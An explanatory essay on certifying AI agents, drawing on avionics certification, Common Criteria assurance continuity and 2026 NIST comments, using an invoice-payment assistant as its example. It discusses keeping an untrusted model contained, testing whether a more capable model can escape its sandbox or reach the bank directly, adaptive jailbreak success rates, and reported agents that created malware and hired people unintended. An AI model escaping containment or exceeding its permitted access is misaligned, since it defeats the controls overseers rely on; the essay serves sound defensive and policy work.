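Aircraft once had a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one platform, and different companies may supply the platform and the applications. The guidance for certifying these systems, DO-297, dates from 2005. It lets a manufacturer earn credit for parts before the whole system is complete, which DO-297 calls incremental acceptance, as Matthews and VanderLeest (2021), in *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, explain. EASA's *Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European aviation regulator, sets out the work in four tasks:

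1. The platform's developer shows that it meets its requirements and documents its usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions that users must respect.
2. Each application's developer works out what resources the application needs and verifies that it stays within the usage domain.
3. The integrator checks the full set of applications, and the platform's configuration, against the usage domain.
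4. The manufacturer installs the system in the aircraft and completes the remaining checks there.

The saving comes from composability, which means that adding an application doesn't invalidate anything already verified about the existing ones. Composability relies on robust partitioning, which has to keep applications isolated even when hardware fails or software misbehaves. The credit is also limited, because a manufacturer that installs an approved platform still has to show that it suits the aircraft and that the applications meet the platform's conditions.

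DO-297 is mainly about faults, though, and an agent also has to withstand attackers. A partition that reliably contains a crashed program may still let a hostile one through. EASA calls DO-297's treatment of cybersecurity inadequate and requires other standards instead, and a draft of *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* from the FAA, the US regulator, does the same.

### The Separation Kernel Protection Profile

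One attempt to certify isolation against attackers used the separation kernel, Rushby's design for making one computer behave like several separate machines. In 2007 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, a reusable set of Common Criteria requirements for such kernels. A certificate from January 2011, listed in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, covers only one release of Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B kernel, on one version of a circuit card with one version of a PowerPC processor.

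The NSA withdrew the profile later in 2011. Its *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the decision to problems with cost, scalability, complexity and keeping assurance up to date on "complex commodity platforms". The agency still considered separation kernels a sound design, according to Aviation Today, but stopped supporting the certification of operating systems in general. Instead, it would look at the evidence for a whole system in its context.

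Vendors still disagreed about the profile nine years later. A spokesperson for SYSGO, which sells a competing system, told Aviation Today that nobody appeared to have maintained the old certificates, so flaws discovered since certification remained in the certified versions. Green Hills called this technically correct but irrelevant, because it had no publicly listed vulnerabilities and gave customers new evidence for each demanding project. An empty vulnerability list is weak evidence if few outsiders examine the product. Providing new evidence is a better answer, but it means customers were relying on that evidence rather than the original certificate.

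Similarly, a certificate for an agent's sandbox might show that the sandbox isolates whatever it is configured to isolate, but the buyer also needs to know which folders, credentials and services the agent can reach.

### What agents lack

Avionics developers can list what each application needs before the aircraft flies, but a general-purpose agent chooses its tools during a task and may write new programs. Avionics developers also keep every component under version control, but a company that rents a model or connects to a remote tool may not find out when the provider changes it.

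The usage domain is worth borrowing for the ordinary parts. For the payment service, it might take a page to cover the format of requests, who may edit the register and who holds the credential. Nobody can list every condition under which a language model behaves well, which is another reason to keep the model out of the certification target.

Partitioning is also weaker in most agents than on avionics platforms. Two avionics applications on one platform have separate memory, but an agent reads different suppliers' emails in the same conversation unless the company starts a new one for each supplier.

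Certification is also harder when agents interact. The Future of Life Institute (2026) told NIST about interacting agents that created malware, hired people outside normal channels and founded a "religion", none of which their designers had intended. It objected to certifying components individually, arguing that monitoring each agent separately can't detect such dynamics. The objection is strong for claims about what a group of agents will do, but weaker for the payment claim, because even a large group of conspiring agents would have to get past the same account check.

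### When a certified product changes

CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the Common Criteria, provides three procedures for keeping assurance up to date:

- Maintenance is for minor changes. The developer analyses the effect of the change, and if the certification body agrees that it is minor, the old certificate also covers the new version.
- Re-evaluation is for major changes. A laboratory examines the new version, reusing whatever earlier results still apply, and the product gets a new certificate.
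- Re-assessment is for a product that hasn't changed but faces new kinds of attack. The laboratory updates its analysis of weaknesses and repeats attack tests where necessary.

The size of a change to an agent doesn't determine which certification procedure it requires, because a small edit can have far-reaching effects on security and a rewrite of many parts may have none. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

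The table applies this to the five premises behind the payment claim. "Keep" means that the earlier evidence still counts.

| Premise | New model | New tool | Edited policy | Upgraded sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is untrusted | Look for hidden reliance on the old model | Keep | Check if the edit removes a rule | Keep |
| Every action is mediated | Keep if the model brings no tools of its own | Check | Keep | Check |
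| The policy is right | Keep | Check | Check | Keep |
| The enforcing code is correct | Keep proofs and code review, repeat attacks | Check any new code | Keep if only the rules changed | Keep if it runs elsewhere |
| The environment confines | Repeat attacks | Check | Keep | Check |

### A new model

Separation's strongest promise is that the company can replace the model without certifying again. CCDB's rules seem to support this, because they treat a change outside the target as probably minor if the interface stays the same. The new model is outside the target and still returns requests in the same format, so the review of the payment service's code and any proof about that code remain valid.

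The company still has to check on paper whether it came to rely on the old model for something without noticing, such as spotting duplicate invoices. It also has to check whether the new model, if hosted, comes with tools that the provider runs, such as web search, because these would be an unreviewed route out of the system.

A more capable model is also better at attacking the boundary that contains it, even if that boundary hasn't changed. If attack tests with the old model found no flaws, that is little evidence that the new model won't find any, since it might discover one in the same hypervisor that the old model missed. CCDB states that maintaining a certificate gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate was issued.

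Re-assessment is the closest fit, because the target is the same but the attacker has improved. The laboratory would let the new model try to leave the environment, reach the bank directly and crash the account check with malformed requests. This is much less work than a full evaluation, especially for an assistant that can make only four kinds of request and runs no code of its own. The promise therefore holds for the code review but not for the attack tests.

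Under the Common Criteria, re-assessment happens only when the certificate holder asks. If the product fails and the holder keeps the report private, the certification body archives the certificate, so a holder who expects the product to fail has a reason not to ask. A certificate for an agent could avoid this problem by listing the models that the laboratory used as attackers and lapsing if the company installs any other model without a new test. If the agent uses a hosted model that may change unannounced, the company would also need regular tests.

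Other claims are less likely to hold when the model is replaced. If a classifier built on the model screens replies for leaks, the classifier is part of the target, and replacing it calls for re-evaluation. The refinement problem also invalidates any argument that replies reveal nothing because the old model might have answered either way.

### A new tool

Suppose the company adds a fifth tool that pays small bills with a company card. Money can now leave without passing through the payment service, so mediation fails until the card tool has its own check. The existing rule compares bank accounts, but a card payment goes to a merchant, so somebody has to decide which merchants are acceptable and write a new rule. The card details are also a new credential to keep out of the agent's reach. Only the premise that the model is untrusted clearly still holds. CCDB treats a change to a product's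 claimed security functions as major, so adding the card tool would require re-evaluation.

A tool that only looks up exchange rates raises far fewer problems. It can't move money, so the payment claim still holds if the tool runs in isolation, has no access to the bank credential or the register, and can contact only the rate service. The claim about leaks needs more care, because the model could put a competitor's price into its request to that service. Requests should therefore contain only two currency codes from a fixed list.

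The company could reuse more evidence if it followed the avionics approach by writing down in advance the rules any new tool must meet. For example, the rules might ban tools from holding payment credentials or writing to the register. A reviewer could then check a new tool against these rules without reviewing the other four again.

### An edited policy

Suppose suppliers often add delivery charges, so the company allows payments up to 5% above the open order. The account check and the environment are unchanged, so payments still go only to registered accounts. But any claim that the company never pays more than it ordered is now false. The reviewer therefore has to check the new rules against each claim separately. A solver like Progent's may be able to confirm that an edit only tightens the rules.

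EASA requires manufacturers to treat configuration data like any other part of the software and to give it the same assurance level as the component that uses it. Under the same principle, the company would treat a rules file as part of the software and assure it to the level of the component that uses it. EASA also requires a tool to be qualified if it could introduce an error into the system, or fail to detect one, unless something else would reveal the error. A model that drafts payment rules could introduce such an error, so either a person has to review its drafts properly or the company has to justify trusting it.

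Two edits that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, the company might first let suppliers update their phone numbers in the register by email. This is safe as long as employees confirm new bank accounts by calling a number from an independent source. If the company later lets employees call the number in the register instead, which is safe only when suppliers can't change it by email, an attacker can email a new phone number, request a new bank account and then answer the confirmation call. A reviewer who compares each edit only with the previous version could approve both, so reviewers should always compare the new version with the certified one.

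The register changes whenever a clerk adds a supplier, and the company can't certify again each time. The certificate therefore has to cover the procedure for changing the register and leave its contents to audits.

### An upgraded sandbox

Suppose the hypervisor's vendor releases a patch for a flaw that lets code escape. If the company installs the patch, it no longer runs the certified configuration, but if it waits, its certificate stays valid for a system with a known flaw. CCDB doesn't automatically treat bug fixes as minor, because nobody can predict how much of the product a fix will affect.

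A change to the execution environment doesn't affect the rules or the account check if the payment service runs on a different machine. The reviewer needs to repeat the checks on confinement, and also those on mediation, because the environment's network settings force payments through the payment service. An upgrade can reset a default or expose an extra folder, and even a move from a process sandbox to a virtual machine can weaken confinement if the virtual machine has a badly chosen mount. The company should install an urgent patch immediately, then try to reach the bank, the credential and a forbidden address from inside the environment. The bank could agree beforehand to accept the results of these tests for a few weeks while the laboratory examines the change.

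### Where official work stands

US agencies are still gathering advice on agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) asked several questions that a certifier would need answered, including how the effect of a control varies with changes to the model, the scaffold or the tools, and what is different about updating an agent. It also asked what documentation from model developers would help the companies that build on their models. A composite evaluation of an agent would depend on that documentation.

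More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March. NIST published a summary of them in May as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information.

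NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative and a project on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. The outline that NIST (2026) released for discussion in January covers predictive AI. An overlay or profile for agents was among the most common requests in the March filings. These documents may eventually supply criteria for a certificate, but the request, the summary and the outline don't set up a scheme for laboratories to certify an agent's architecture.

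Existing AI certificates and audits can seem more relevant than they are. ISO/IEC 42001, which some filings cited, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so meeting it doesn't establish that a particular agent's account check works. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits examine the company that develops a model, so the invoice company could still build an unsafe assistant on a model whose developer passed.

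### Whether to require a particular design

Many filings asked for separation that would make certification easier. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's roundup of the comments, lists Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike among those who argued for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. Other filings cited research in which adaptive attacks got past defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time, though current models resist far better in some tests.

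Anthropic warned NIST against mandating designs while developers are still working out which ones are most effective and easiest to secure. It wanted the government to focus on shared ways of measuring security. The trade association CCIA (2026) similarly argued that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them meaningfully safer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA, a software industry group, objected that agents are hard to control with fixed rules because they switch between tools and behave unpredictably. ACT, which represents app developers, worried that requirements written for the largest companies would shut out small ones.

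Both sides have commercial interests. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Anthropic sells agents that a mandate would constrain. Asking for an enforcement layer is also different from asking for a law, and the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks.

The two sides agree that containment is needed. Anthropic also told NIST that security architectures that depend on perfect model behaviour "will eventually fail", and that the environment should contain whatever gets past the model. It objects to rules that fix the details, and its own products illustrate the problem. Claude Cowork originally confined the agent's loop, while Anthropic's hosted service became safer when the loop moved out of the container, so a rule about where the loop must run would have prohibited one of these designs. Cognition, which makes the coding agent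 Devin, asked NIST to favour virtual machines over containers, and a mandate that specific could also become outdated.

A law that merely required a deterministic layer would be too loose, because a company could comply with one whose only rule was "allow everything". Regulators could instead require companies to state what their agent will never do, name the parts of the system this depends on, and provide evidence for each part after every relevant change. The invoice company could meet this requirement with its payment service. The developer of a general-purpose coding agent would have to make a narrower claim, perhaps only about which files and networks the agent can reach, and customers could see from the certificate how limited that claim was.
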